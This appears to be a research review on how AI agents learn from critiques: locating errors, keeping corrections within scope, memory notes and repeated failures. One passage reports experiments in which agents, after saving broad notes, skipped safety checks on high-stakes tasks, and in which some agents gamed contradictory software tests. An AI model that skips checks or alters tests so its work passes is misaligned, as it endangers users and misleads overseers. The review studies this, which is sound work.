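Saying where an error occurred is one of the easiest parts of a critique to write. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) had PaLM 2 solve simple reasoning tasks step by step, such as sorting words or tracking objects as people swapped them. They marked the first wrong step in each solution but gave the model no explanation of the error.

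A program then deleted everything from that step onwards. It sampled up to eight new versions of the step from the model, kept one that differed from the original, and had the model finish the solution. The model was never told that it had made a mistake. The only information it got was that the program had chosen this step and wouldn't accept the same one again.

Restarting from the true location of the error corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, and averaged 28% across five tasks. Restarting from a random step corrected half as many, 14% on average.

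Restarting from the true location also did less harm than restarting from a random one. Some solutions had reached the right answer despite a wrong step, and restarting sometimes made that answer wrong. On problems about matching brackets, this happened to 6.8% of these answers with the true location and 15.9% with a random one. In a simulation, the gains from restarting were larger than the losses on most tasks once the location was right 60% to 70% of the time.

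The models of 2023 struggled to locate mistakes themselves. GPT-4, the best of them, identified the first mistake, or the absence of one, in only 52.9% of solutions. Later models are much more capable, but the difficulty seems to have lasted for some time. *LLMs cannot spot math errors, even when allowed to peek into the solution* (2025) tested whether models could find the error in a student's solution when given the reference solution. The result suggests that a critic may pick the wrong step even when it has the right answer.

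### Critiques compared with the agent's own experience

In *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether an agent still needs critiques if it can study records of its own attempts and their outcomes. They used τ-bench, the earlier version of the customer-service benchmark. Their critic had no reference solutions. It learned to predict in words how a conversation would go after a given action and based its critique on that prediction. The agent used the critique to revise its action once, then trained to produce the revised action directly.

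Two of their comparisons isolate parts of this process. In one, the agent revised its action after reading records of four of its own attempts, without a critique. In the other, a critic judged several possible actions and the agent learned to take the best one, so the critique served only to rank them. The table shows success rates in per cent. The agents trained only on retail tasks, so the airline figures measure transfer to a new set of rules.

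| What the agent learned from | Retail, Qwen2.5-7B | Airline, Qwen2.5-7B | Retail, QwQ-32B | Airline, QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards alone (PPO, a standard method) | 31 | 14 | 52 | 41 |
| Records of four attempts | 24 | 14 | 35 | 29 |
| Critiques as a ranking | 29 | 19 | 51 | 36 |
| Critiques as advice for revision | 42 | 22 | 56 | 43 |

Reading the critique worked better than ranking with it, by 3 to 13 points in every column. The agents also improved more from critiques than from records of their own attempts, because a record shows that a refund failed but the agent still has to work out why. The advantage of critiques over plain rewards was large for the smaller model on retail tasks and only 2 to 4 points for the larger one.

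On difficult mathematics problems, critiques had no consistent advantage. The smaller model did slightly better with records of its attempts, and the larger one with plain rewards. Hong and colleagues point out that a mathematics solution is a single action in their setup, so the critic has no later events to predict and can't trace a failure to a particular action.

Other agent studies combine critiques with other changes. In their review of earlier work, Zeng and colleagues describe Critique-Guided Improvement, which trains a separate critic and an agent that revises its actions, and Early Experience, in which an agent writes why an expert's action beats an alternative. CAST gives a tool-calling agent the verdicts of a separate critic. A gain from any of these systems could come from the expert actions, the extra model or the verdicts, not only from the explanations. The comparison between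 correction only and critique only is valuable because little else changes.

### Why the findings differ

The results seem to conflict. Explanations helped shopping and customer-service agents more than corrected actions did. In mathematics, a bare verdict produced much of the improvement, and for many simple reasoning errors, identifying the error's location was enough to get it fixed.

The results conflict partly because corrections differ in what they contain. A corrected mathematics solution already includes its reasoning, while a corrected tool call gives only the action, so an explanation can add the reason. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on critiques alone and on successful refinements alone, and the refinements worked better, by 0.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Base and 5.2 for Qwen3-8B. Critiques worked better for agents, but this doesn't show that explanations are always better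 than corrections.

The studies also differ in how the learner uses the feedback. Tyen and colleagues measured whether a model could repair the same solution, which may only require trying something else at the right step. Zeng and colleagues tested agents on new tasks, where knowing why a mistake happened is more likely to help than knowing where it happened.

An agent can still learn a rule from bare verdicts if it gets enough of them and sometimes succeeds. In Critique-GRPO, a model whose only feedback on failures is "incorrect" can find a correct solution to one problem by chance and apply what it learned to others. This may be why the large advantage of critiques on the hardest problems shrank to about 2 points after training.

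The agent's strength probably matters too. Full CAFT improved on action distillation by only 2.7 and 1.4 points for Gemma 4 31B, but by 10.7 points in both environments for the smallest model, Gemma 4 E2B. But a low starting score doesn't guarantee a large benefit. On WebShop, E2B started at 43.1% and E4B at 42.1%, yet critiques added 10.7 points for E2B and only 3.4 for E4B. E4B had already learned more from the corrected actions, which left less room for critiques to improve its score.

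## Does a correction stay within the cases it was meant for?

An agent can learn exactly what a critic wrote and still apply it to the wrong customers. An update that changes the refund step but not the lookup or the message still does harm if it also redirects refunds that should have gone to a gift card.

Suppose the airline agent's critic writes only the rule "Refunds go back to the original payment method." She is thinking of cancellations, for which the rule is correct. The agent then receives three kinds of request.

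| Kind of case | Request | Right response | If the agent follows the sentence too widely |
|---|---|---|---|
| In scope | Cancel a booking paid by credit card | Refund the credit card | Refunds the credit card: right |
| Near scope | Move to a cheaper flight, with the difference to a gift card | Put the difference on the gift card | Sends the difference to the credit card: wrong |
| Out of scope | "How many bags can I bring?" | State the allowance | Adds an irrelevant line about refunds |

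The near-scope case is the dangerous one because many people would call the difference a refund, so the critic's sentence literally covers it. The agent will get this case right only if it already knows the exception, finds it in the airline's policy, or asks.

### Measuring how far a correction spreads

Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) appear to have made the first systematic measurement of this problem, in *RLVF* (reinforcement learning from verbal feedback). They assembled 100 pieces of feedback, half from GPT-4 and half their own, each of which applied only in some contexts. One piece of feedback was to answer specific Python coding questions with a code snippet and no explanation. A request for a basic queue class in Python was in scope. Questions about C++ libraries, or about whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing, were near-scope, and a question about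 the Haitian revolution was out of scope.

For each test prompt, they compared the model's response before it received the feedback with its response afterwards. The comparison gave a score *s* between −1 and 1, which was positive if the new response followed the feedback better than the old one and negative if it followed it worse. Simple rules produced the scores for 14 pieces of feedback, such as those about length, and GPT-4 judged the rest. Two averages summarise the results:

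- S_in is the average of *s* over in-scope prompts, where a high score is good.
- S_out is the average of |*s*| over near-scope and out-of-scope prompts, where any change is unwelcome and a low score is good.

The combined score is

(S_in + 1 − S_out) / 2.

When Stephan and colleagues put the feedback in the model's prompt, S_in was 0.677 and S_out was 0.503, for a combined score of (0.677 + 1 − 0.503) / 2 = 0.587. This is only a little above 0.5, the score a model would get by ignoring all feedback (S_in = S_out = 0) or by following all of it perfectly on every prompt (S_in = S_out = 1). Only scores above 0.5 show that the model distinguishes where feedback applies.

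### How C3PO teaches the boundary

Stephan and colleagues also proposed a training method, Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization, or C3PO. It turns one sentence of feedback into a set of training examples:

1. GPT-4 lists categories of prompts in which the feedback might matter.
2. For each category, GPT-4 writes in-scope prompts and near-scope prompts. The near-scope prompts resemble the feedback in wording or topic, but the feedback shouldn't affect the answer. Out-of-scope prompts come from a public collection and don't depend on the feedback.
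3. The original model, π₀, answers all the prompts without seeing the feedback.
4. For in-scope prompts only, π₀ revises its answer y⁻ to follow the feedback, which produces a better answer y⁺.

On the in-scope prompts, C3PO uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Its loss is

−log σ( log[π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − log[π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] ),

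where π is the model in training and σ again squeezes numbers into the range from 0 to 1. At the start π equals π₀, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training makes the credit-card refund three times as likely and the gift-card refund half as likely, the difference in the brackets becomes log 6 and the loss falls to about 0.15.

On all other prompts, the model practises its own original answers with the ordinary imitation loss, −log π(y | x). The full loss is

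L = L_DPO(in-scope) + λ₁ L_imitate(out-of-scope) + λ₂ L_imitate(near-scope),

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly training protects the old behaviour. For the airline agent, the gift-card payment after a flight change would be one of the answers to preserve.

The protection matters because preference training exaggerates whatever distinguishes the revised answers from the originals. Stephan and colleagues derive the ideal result of such training on data of this kind:

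π*(y | x) ∝ ( π⁺(y | x) / π⁻(y | x)^(1−β) )^(1/β),

where π⁻ is the model that wrote the original answers, π⁺ is the same model when it revises them, and β is a setting that controls how far training may move the model. With β = 1, the trained model simply copies π⁺. With β = 0.5, it makes every shift in log-odds twice as large. If the critique raises the chance of a credit-card refund from 10% to 50%, the trained agent will choose it 90% of the time. But if revising an answer also happens to lower the chance of opening with "Cancelled" from 60% to 50%, training will lower it further, to 40%.

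### What the comparison found

All the methods started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a small open model. The scores are averages over the 100 pieces of feedback.

| Method | S_in | S_out | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 | 0.587 |
| Feedback in the prompt, with reasoning first about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 | 0.578 |
| Imitation of the revised answers | 0.470 | 0.269 | 0.6005 |
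| Imitation, plus near-scope and out-of-scope cases | 0.367 | 0.133 | 0.617 |
| Preference training on in-scope cases only (DPO) | 0.326 | 0.517 | 0.4045 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 | 0.7065 |

The model followed the feedback best when it was in the prompt, but its other answers also changed a lot, despite an instruction to apply the feedback only where relevant. Having the model reason first about whether the feedback was relevant mostly made it less likely to follow the feedback, both where it applied and where it didn't, so the combined score hardly changed.

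Preference training without the boundary cases did worse than leaving the model alone. It changed behaviour more outside the scope than it improved behaviour inside it. One possible reason is that the DPO loss depends only on the gap in likelihood between the two answers, so training can reduce the loss by making both less likely, as long as the worse answer becomes less likely by a larger factor. The model may then drift toward some third kind of answer. The imitation terms in C3PO would limit this drift, which could explain why adding them raised S_in as well as lowering S_out.

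When the model was trained to imitate revised answers, much as in the work of Scheurer and colleagues, boundary cases halved S_out but also lowered S_in. Boundary cases therefore reduced over-application under both kinds of training, but with preference training they did so without making the model follow the feedback less. The model also followed the feedback much less often in scope when C3PO used a stricter constraint, which required matching the original model's whole probability distribution on out-of-scope prompts rather than just imitating its answers.

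S_out counts every difference as positive, so random variation between two answers raises it, whereas in S_in such differences tend to cancel out. Some of C3PO's 0.150 may therefore be noise. GPT-4 wrote half the feedback and the near-scope prompts, and judged most of the answers, so the test could miss boundaries that GPT-4 itself gets wrong.

Every method in the table used the feedback sentence, either directly in the prompt or through revisions that the model wrote with the sentence in view. The experiment shows that a model can apply a correct critique to cases it wasn't meant for. No method received bare rejections, so the experiment can't show whether models overapply critiques more than rejections.

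A critique identifies a fault but often omits the limits of the correction. Examples of where not to apply the correction can supply those limits, but only if whoever writes them knows the limits. GPT-4 had only the feedback sentence and its general knowledge to work from. That is enough to distinguish a C++ question from a Python question, but not to determine that this airline treats flight changes differently from cancellations. Given the sentence about refunds, GPT-4 might write flight changes as in-scope prompts, and C3PO would then train the agent to wrongly apply the correction to them. For rules like this, the near-scope cases have to come from the airline's policy or from a critic who knows it.

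A company would also need to combine many corrections. In a first test, Stephan and colleagues trained a separate weight change for each of 20 pieces of feedback, then added the changes together in pairs. The combined models followed both pieces of feedback about as well as models with a single change followed one, and their other behaviour changed no more. Combining hundreds of corrections in one agent would be a much harder test.

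### Writing the condition into the correction

A critic can also state in the correction which cases it applies to. In *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022) let developers correct a text classifier with conditional sentences such as "If food is described as bomb, then food is good". This patch should change how the classifier reads "The tacos were the bomb", but not how it reads a report that the authorities found a bomb in the restaurant.

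The classifier decides separately whether the patch applies and what it implies. For an input x, the corrected prediction is

g(x, c) × I(x, q) + (1 − g(x, c)) × f(x).

Here f is the original prediction, I is a prediction that takes the patch into account, and g is the probability that the condition holds. Suppose f gives the taco sentence a 20% chance of being positive, I gives it 95%, and g is 0.9. The corrected prediction is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 87.5%. For the police report, if f is 10%, I is 95% and g is 0.05, the prediction rises only to about 14%.

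Murty and colleagues trained both parts on short artificial examples. To stop the classifier from relying on words it already knew, they replaced some of them with invented ones, such as "wug", whose meaning changed from example to example. The classifier could get an invented word's meaning only from the patch.

On template sentences about restaurants, the patched classifier gave the right answer every time a patch applied and never changed its answer when the patch didn't. With the patch text simply placed in front of the input instead, the classifier was right in 68.7% of cases where a label-changing patch applied and changed its answer in 36.2% of cases where it didn't. Real reviews were harder. On reviews that praised the food but not the service, or the reverse, patches telling the classifier which to judge raised agreement with the intended label from 52.1% to 79.6%. The classifier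 kept its original answer in 99.4% of cases outside the patches' conditions. Fine-tuning needed as many as 100 labelled examples to match the gains from one to seven patches, and it sometimes introduced new errors.

Current models can follow a simple written condition without a special component for it. *Test, then Route* (2026) gave Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, rules with a condition and an action for each outcome, such as block or allow. The model chose the correct action on 98.4% of 228 items. These rules stated the whole condition in a short template. An equivalent rule for the airline agent would be "If the customer cancels, refund the original payment method; if she changes flights, let her choose."

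### Have newer models learned when to hold back?

More recent tests put a user's preferences in an assistant's memory and leave the assistant to work out when they apply. Most of these preferences don't correct a failure, but they create the same problem, because the assistant has a valid instruction and isn't told whether it covers a new request.

In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) had ten models write formal messages, such as a letter to a tax official, for ten invented users. Each user's memory held five preferences about things like tone, formatting and nicknames. Bold text might suit the tax letter, but a humorous tone would not. Three people labelled which preferences were appropriate for each message, and the researchers kept only the cases on which all three agreed.

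One of the models was Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3, the next version of the model that Stephan and colleagues used. The table gives the percentage of preferences that each model applied. The combined scores are calculated from these rates using Stephan and colleagues' formula. The last column is for a prompt that told the model to leave out unsuitable preferences.

| Model | Applied when appropriate | Applied when inappropriate | Combined score | Combined score, selective prompt |
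|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 49.8 | 38.5 | 0.556 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.7 | 86.5 | 0.511 | 0.860 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6 | 61.2 | 0.632 | 0.721 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.9 | 53.0 | 0.675 | 0.854 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.3 | 41.0 | 0.732 | 0.825 |

(These scores aren't directly comparable with C3PO's 0.7065, which measures changes from an original model on different prompts.)

With the ordinary prompt, all four newer models applied suitable preferences far more often than Mistral did, but they also applied unsuitable ones more often. Mistral misused preferences less often because it followed them less often in general. GPT-5.2 distinguished suitable from unsuitable preferences much better than Mistral, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly distinguished them at all. Every model could list all of a user's preferences when asked, so forgetting doesn't explain the errors.

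Explicit reasoning made the models apply both suitable and unsuitable preferences more often. The selective prompt helped much more, cutting Gemini 3 Pro's misuse from 86.5% to 12.8% while lowering its appropriate use by less than 4 points. The 2024 Mistral model in the earlier experiment was also told to be selective but still over-applied the feedback, so newer models may be better at following such an instruction. But formal letters are a fairly easy test of scope because their conventions are familiar.

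*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested newer models on subtler boundaries. Each of its 1,227 pairs placed the same preference and request in two situations, and the preference applied in only one of them. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market counter. He has plenty of credit on his wristband in one situation and only enough for the self-serve urn in the other.

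Claude Opus 5 picked the right reply from four options in both situations, but when it had to write its own, it told the user with little credit to skip the urn and get coffee at another shop later. Across all pairs, Claude Opus 5 got both situations right 66.4% of the time when choosing from four replies, and GPT-6 Astra did so 57.9% of the time. When these two models wrote their own replies, the figures fell to 9.3% and 17.9%. All eight models tested used the preference in both situations in most pairs, from 71.0% for GPT-6 Astra to 92.0% for Grok 4.6.

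The scores for written answers are somewhat harsh. Lu and colleagues left out answers that covered both possibilities, such as "Choose X if alone, but Y if with company", although a user might find these helpful. Another model judged the answers, and success required both answers to complete the request and handle the preference correctly. Even so, an explicit warning that a true preference may not apply reduced GPT-6 Astra's use of the preference in both situations only from 71.0% to 54.0%.

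Neither test allows a direct comparison between the 2024 Mistral model and the newest systems, because *PairPref* didn't include a Mistral model. Together they suggest that current models follow instructions more reliably and can recognise many boundaries, particularly when a prompt draws attention to them, but that they still apply what they remember by default.

Filtering memories by relevance is unlikely to solve this. Lu and colleagues tried a classifier that saw only the preference and the request, and it marked the preference for use in both situations in 99.4% of pairs. The coffee preference is relevant to any coffee order, just as a rule about refunds is relevant to any request that returns money, but whether either applies depends on a further fact about the situation.

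### When the agent writes the rule itself

Many agents keep notes on what users tell them, so they must decide how broadly to record a correction. A single comment may contain both a lasting preference and a detail of the current job. The simulated users in *Learning What to Keep* (2026) give such feedback, for example by requesting a different style and supplying information that the agent missed. An agent that saves all of it will carry the details of one job into the next.

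*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways an agent can apply a valid lesson too broadly. Overgeneralization happens at write time if the stored memory covers situations to which the original conversation doesn't justify applying the lesson. It happens at read time if the agent applies the memory to situations beyond those it covers as written. For example, if the airline agent notes "Refund the original payment method" after a correction about cancellations, the note is too broad. If the note mentions cancellations but the agent still applies it to a flight change, the error happens at read time. Storing the full transcript of the conversation doesn't widen the lesson's original scope, so any misuse of the transcript is a read-time error.

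In the main experiment, agents did small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user objected with a remark like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent wrote a note. Later, a new session was given that note and simulated high-stakes tasks in which a check would have revealed a problem. A judge model rated the stakes of the chores at a median of 2 out of 10 and those of the later tasks at a median of 9.

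With no memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check less than 1% of the time. With its own notes, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81% of episodes, depending on the kind of task, and Opus did so in 35% to 58%. With raw transcripts, the rates for the two models ranged from 10% to 60%. Rewriting the conversation as a note usually raised the rate, but the models still over-applied corrections when the original wording was kept.

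The judge model rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the user's instruction. "You don't need to keep asking me" does sound like a lasting rule, and some users would mean it as one. But the agents also skipped safety checks that they could have run without involving the user, and the user had never complained about those. A note's breadth didn't consistently predict how often the agent acted unsafely, so correcting the notes alone may not be enough.

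Another of their experiments is closer to a critique. Users described a setback, such as a failed exam, caused by feedback that had let errors through, and they complained about getting reassurance instead of correction. The complaint was fair, but agents that had made a note of it began to find faults in sound work. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly criticised about 1% of sound arguments without the note and 60% with it.

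More capable models were not consistently less affected. In a third experiment, agents learned from legitimate repairs that they should update outdated software tests, then worked on programming tasks whose tests contradicted the specification, where the honest response was to leave the tests alone. The notes raised the rate of cheating by 4 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 45 for the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, but by only 1 for Claude Fable 5, the strongest model in the comparison. Liang and colleagues loaded every note automatically and built the tasks to expose this failure, so the rates don't predict how often it happens in ordinary use.

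Rules can also be too narrow. *AIR* (2026), which describes a system for responding to agents' safety incidents, had GPT-5 write rules from examples of risky behaviour. Some rules fitted the example too closely and others were too abstract to be much use, so *AIR* recommends that people check and correct them.

*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for coding agents that records the limits of each correction. When a user corrects the agent, the system extracts the behaviour the user wants and its scope, conditions and exceptions. If the scope is unclear, the rule stays inactive. Before the system uses an automatic check for a rule, it generates examples that comply with the rule, examples that violate it, and examples to which it doesn't apply. A separate model call must then give each example the expected label. The examples to which the rule doesn't apply serve much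 the same purpose as C3PO's near-scope prompts, except that they test a check instead of training the agent.

*TellOnce* reduced the number of corrections that agents failed to follow on later tasks. But Zhou and colleagues counted only violations of preferences that applied, so an agent that followed a correction everywhere would lose nothing on that measure. It might lose points on the task itself, but only if following the correction where it didn't apply spoiled the result.

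## Why do agents sometimes repeat a failure that has been explained to them?

Agents sometimes fail to follow a correct critique even when they retry the task that prompted it. For example, an airline's customer service agent might refund a cancelled booking to a gift card, read a critique explaining that such refunds go back to the original payment method, and then choose the gift card again. A critique in the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so whatever made the model likely to choose the gift card the first time is still there on the second attempt, and the critique has to outweigh it.

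### Retrying with a written reflection

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, built an early system that learns from critiques without any training:

1. The agent attempts a task.
2. An evaluator decides whether the attempt succeeded.
3. After a failure, a language model reads the trajectory and the verdict, and writes a reflection on what went wrong and what to do next time.
4. The program stores the reflection, usually keeping only the last one to three.
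5. The agent starts the task again with the stored reflections in its prompt.

In one example, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It found the mug on desk 1, where the lamp also stood, then walked to desk 2 and tried twice to switch on a lamp that wasn't there. In its reflection, the agent wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. The diagnosis was doubtful, since the agent also picked up the mug first on its second attempt, which succeeded, but the reflection included the lamp's correct location.

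With reflections, agents completed 130 of 134 simulated household tasks over 12 rounds. Agents that retried without reflections stopped improving after six or seven rounds. On 50 hard programming problems, GPT-4 solved 60% in a single try. Running tests and retrying without a written reflection left the figure at 60%. Reflecting without tests lowered it to 52%, because the agent couldn't tell when its program was already correct and broke it by making changes. Using both tests and reflections raised it to 68%.

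Having agents write reflections on their failures didn't always help. A weaker model, StarChat-beta, solved 26% of a set of programming problems with or without reflections. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent wrote unhelpful reflections and hadn't improved after four rounds.

### Accurate feedback can still fail

A retry in Reflexion may fail only because the agent misdiagnosed its own mistake, and the program stores wrong lessons as readily as right ones. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reduced this problem by using a separate critic, GPT-4.1 mini, which saw the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution. A solver answered a question and, if it was wrong, read a critique and tried again, for up to ten rounds. Its prompt contained all its earlier answers and critiques. A filter hid the correct final answer if a critique revealed it.

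The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking. Critiques helped them considerably. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, reached 73.3% on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems, 26.7 points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But every solver levelled off below the accuracy it would have reached by using all the sound feedback it received. Even the best ones ended 15 to 25 points short of that level on AIME and 3 to 8 points short on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

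Another model, o4-mini, sorted the problems that Claude never solved on four benchmarks. It attributed between 62.8% and 100% of these failures to the solver's handling of the feedback, and most of the rest to poor feedback. People who checked a sample agreed with its labels 96% of the time. (Two of the three 100% figures are for AIME, which has only 30 problems in total.)

Jiang and colleagues call repeated failures after feedback "feedback resistance", but the label also covers solvers that understand a critique but can't carry it out. For example, no solver exceeded 20% on five-digit multiplication under unfamiliar hexadecimal rules, and the arithmetic may have been the obstacle. Multiple-choice questions give clearer evidence of repetition. MMLU, a general-knowledge test, has four options per question, so a solver that crossed off its wrong answers would need at most four attempts. Instead,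 the solvers often kept choosing the same one or two options round after round.

Jiang and colleagues tested several explanations, but none worked. Solvers that were more confident in their first answers weren't harder to correct. Familiar subjects and longer solutions made little difference either, and different models got stuck on different questions. More random sampling barely helped. Drawing 25 answers and discarding any the solver had already given helped more, which suggests that repetition was part of the problem, but accuracy still fell short of the target.

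Newer models can also fail to fix a fault that has been explained to them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues supplemented their planted errors with 1,000 more natural cases. With feedback, Gemini 3 Flash resolved 89% of the issues, up from 70% without it. Qwen3-8B improved from 26% to 53%, which left nearly half unresolved.

None of the explanations that Jiang and colleagues tested concerns the wrong answers themselves, which stayed in the solver's prompt beside the critiques.

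### How a record of the failure can encourage it

When a tool call fails, the program that runs the agent usually adds the call and its error message to the conversation and lets the model continue. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured what this record does to very small models. Let C be the conversation before the attempt, a the action that fails, and o the error message. The corrective gain is

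G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C, a, o),

where π is the probability that the model writes the action. The gain is positive if the record makes the failed action less likely, as it should, and negative if the record makes it more likely.

The record contains both the text of the failed action and the news that it failed. To separate their effects, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral observation o₀, such as "Call recorded":

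- Copying part = log π(a | C, a, o₀) − log π(a | C)
- Meaning part = log π(a | C, a, o) − log π(a | C, a, o₀)

The two parts add up to −G. Here are some invented numbers for the airline agent:

| What the agent sees | Chance of a gift-card refund |
|---|---|
| The conversation before the refund | 10% |
| The same, plus its gift-card refund and "Call recorded" | 50% |
| The same, plus its gift-card refund and an error message | 40% |

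The copying part is log(0.50/0.10) = 1.61 and the meaning part is log(0.40/0.50) = −0.22, so the gain is −1.39. The error message makes the refund less likely, but not by enough to cancel the effect of seeing the refund in the conversation.

Gumaan tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters in a simulated office with twelve tools. He made the failing calls by altering correct ones, for example by misspelling a tool's name or writing a date in the wrong format. The gain was negative for every model. When the model had to choose among four candidate calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it. Copying accounted for 83% of the effect.

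In a second environment, three of the models repaired Python programs. There, the error messages slightly lowered the probability of the failed program, but copying raised it far more. Across both environments, the record made each token of the failed action about 2.8 times as likely on average.

A higher probability doesn't always produce a repeat. If the models always wrote the most likely token, they would have repeated the exact failed office call in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure. Almost all of those repeats came from the three SmolLM2 models, which had rates of 27% to 43%. The two Qwen models and the Llama model had rates of 0% to 3%.

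Changing the error message had little effect on how often agents repeated a failed call. A long message that named the right argument worked no better than a bare error category. Quoting the failed call in the message made repetition slightly more likely, and a second failure with the same call made further repetition much more likely.

### Removing the failed call or forbidding it

If the text of a failed call causes the model to repeat it, the program can remove that text. Gumaan replaced the failed call with a short description, such as a note that `find_contact` had failed because of an unrecognised argument name. This removed 76% of the effect. Replacing the call with only "attempt 1 failed" worked at least as well, so the diagnosis wasn't needed to stop the copying, though the model may still need it to find the right call.

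An instruction not to repeat failed calls left the probability of repetition almost unchanged. Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B work through 24 tasks by itself, with up to six steps for each:

| What happens after a failed call | Failed calls that repeat an earlier one | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| The call and the error stay in the conversation | 31% | 10 |
| The same, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 14 |
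| A short description replaces the call | 16% | 8 |
| The program deletes the attempt | 80% | 8 |
| The call stays, but the program blocks exact repeats | 8% | 10 |

Deleting the failed attempt produced by far the most repetition, even though it removes the text that the model might copy. The agent always chose its most likely action, so returning it to the original conversation led to the same call. These failing calls were the agent's own first choices, whereas those in the earlier measurements were ones that the models wouldn't have chosen by themselves. With more random sampling, deletion would probably do less harm.

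When repeated calls were blocked, the agent in one task kept the same faulty call and added pieces of the error message to it as an extra argument.

Less repetition didn't lead to more solved tasks. The agent solved the most tasks when given the instruction, although the effects of the instruction and the description on repetition could both be due to chance. Gumaan doesn't know why the instruction helped. About 18% of the agent's actions were ordinary prose where the task required a tool call, and rearranging the conversation wouldn't fix that.

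This is a preprint by a single author, and the free-running test covers one tiny model. The effects were milder in larger models of the same family, mostly because those models copied less. If the trend continued, the gain would reach zero between 20 and 79 billion parameters, depending on which models are included in the fit, but Gumaan warns against treating that as a prediction.

### What happens in larger models

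*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models make more errors when their history contains more errors, and that increasing model size doesn't remove this effect. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open models answered science questions after seeing wrong answers, and more than 75% of the wrong answers they gave were ones they had seen.

Recognising the mistake isn't always enough. *Contextual Drag* (2026) examined cases where a model correctly judged a draft solution wrong before trying again. On a number puzzle, GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than without a draft. Nemotron models partly recovered, and sometimes did better than without a draft.

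Tool-using agents can also have the opposite problem, failing to repeat a call when they should. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on errors that called for different responses. The agent should repeat the call after a dropped connection, change it after a wrong argument, and stop and tell the user after a refusal of access. When the error was left in the conversation in the usual way, five of the first six models repeated the call after a temporary failure at most 37% of the time.

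Woo and colleagues next removed the failed call and put the error, with a sentence of advice, in a note at the end of the user's earlier message. Most models then responded well to temporary and fixable errors, but the Llama models kept calling the tool when they should have stopped. In those cases, Llama-3.3-70B stopped 2% of the time, down from 95% with the usual record. When the failed call stayed in place and the same note followed in a new user message, it stopped every time.

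Llama-3.1-8B stopped in 59 of 60 cases when the note came in a new message after the failed call, but in none of 60 when the note was instead strengthened with the words "Do not call any tool again". The new message seems to matter more than keeping the failed call. Averaged over all the models, removing the call lowered the stopping rate by only 2 to 4 points if the note still had its own message.

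The content of the advice also matters. Woo and colleagues built a system that detects errors and adds these notes automatically, which raised success on a benchmark of tool failures by 10 to 14 points. But its rules gave the right advice for only 29.8% of the errors. A program with access to the exact type of each failure scored another 17 to 19 points higher, even though it put its advice in the less effective place, inside the tool's error message.

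For frontier models, the closest evidence comes from Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They took 319 unfinished tasks in which an agent had entered a wrong value, then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from there. Each continuation was scored on the next two or three entries that still needed correct values:

| Change to the history | Entries completed correctly |
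|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| A neutral note after the error | 51% |
| A truthful note that names the error and gives the correct value | 66% |
| A false record in which the agent had entered the correct value | 44% |

The false record did worst, even though it puts the correct value in the agent's own call. It should have done best if copying were the main influence. These models benefited from a critique placed beside the original error, and did worse when the history hid the error.

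The truthful note included the answer, so the experiment can't show how much the diagnosis helped. The mistakes came from other models, and 71% of the runs used all 24 steps, so some errors may have remained because the agent had no steps left. The score counts correct entries rather than repeated mistakes, so it doesn't establish whether frontier agents have a negative corrective gain.

### Naming the thing to avoid

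A critique can bring the failed action back into the prompt even if the program has removed the original call. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) studied this risk in chatbots in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*. They told each model to avoid one topic, such as American universities, and discuss a related one, such as British universities. The table gives the percentage of replies that mentioned the forbidden topic.

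| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-7B | 33 | 36 |
| OpenHermes-13B | 34 | 34 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33 | 25 |
| GPT-4 | 33 | 13 |

The instruction did not help the two OpenHermes models, but it worked fairly well for GPT-4. Training on pairs of original and revised replies lowered the OpenHermes models' rates with the instruction to 17% and 15%. Naming a forbidden topic is therefore a risk mainly for models that follow instructions poorly.

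*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) analysed cases in which a model used a word it had been told not to use. In just over a quarter of these failures, naming the word had made it more likely. In another 40%, the instruction had made the word clearly less likely, but not enough to prevent its use. The paper suggests forbidding a category instead, such as "any cities" in place of "Paris".

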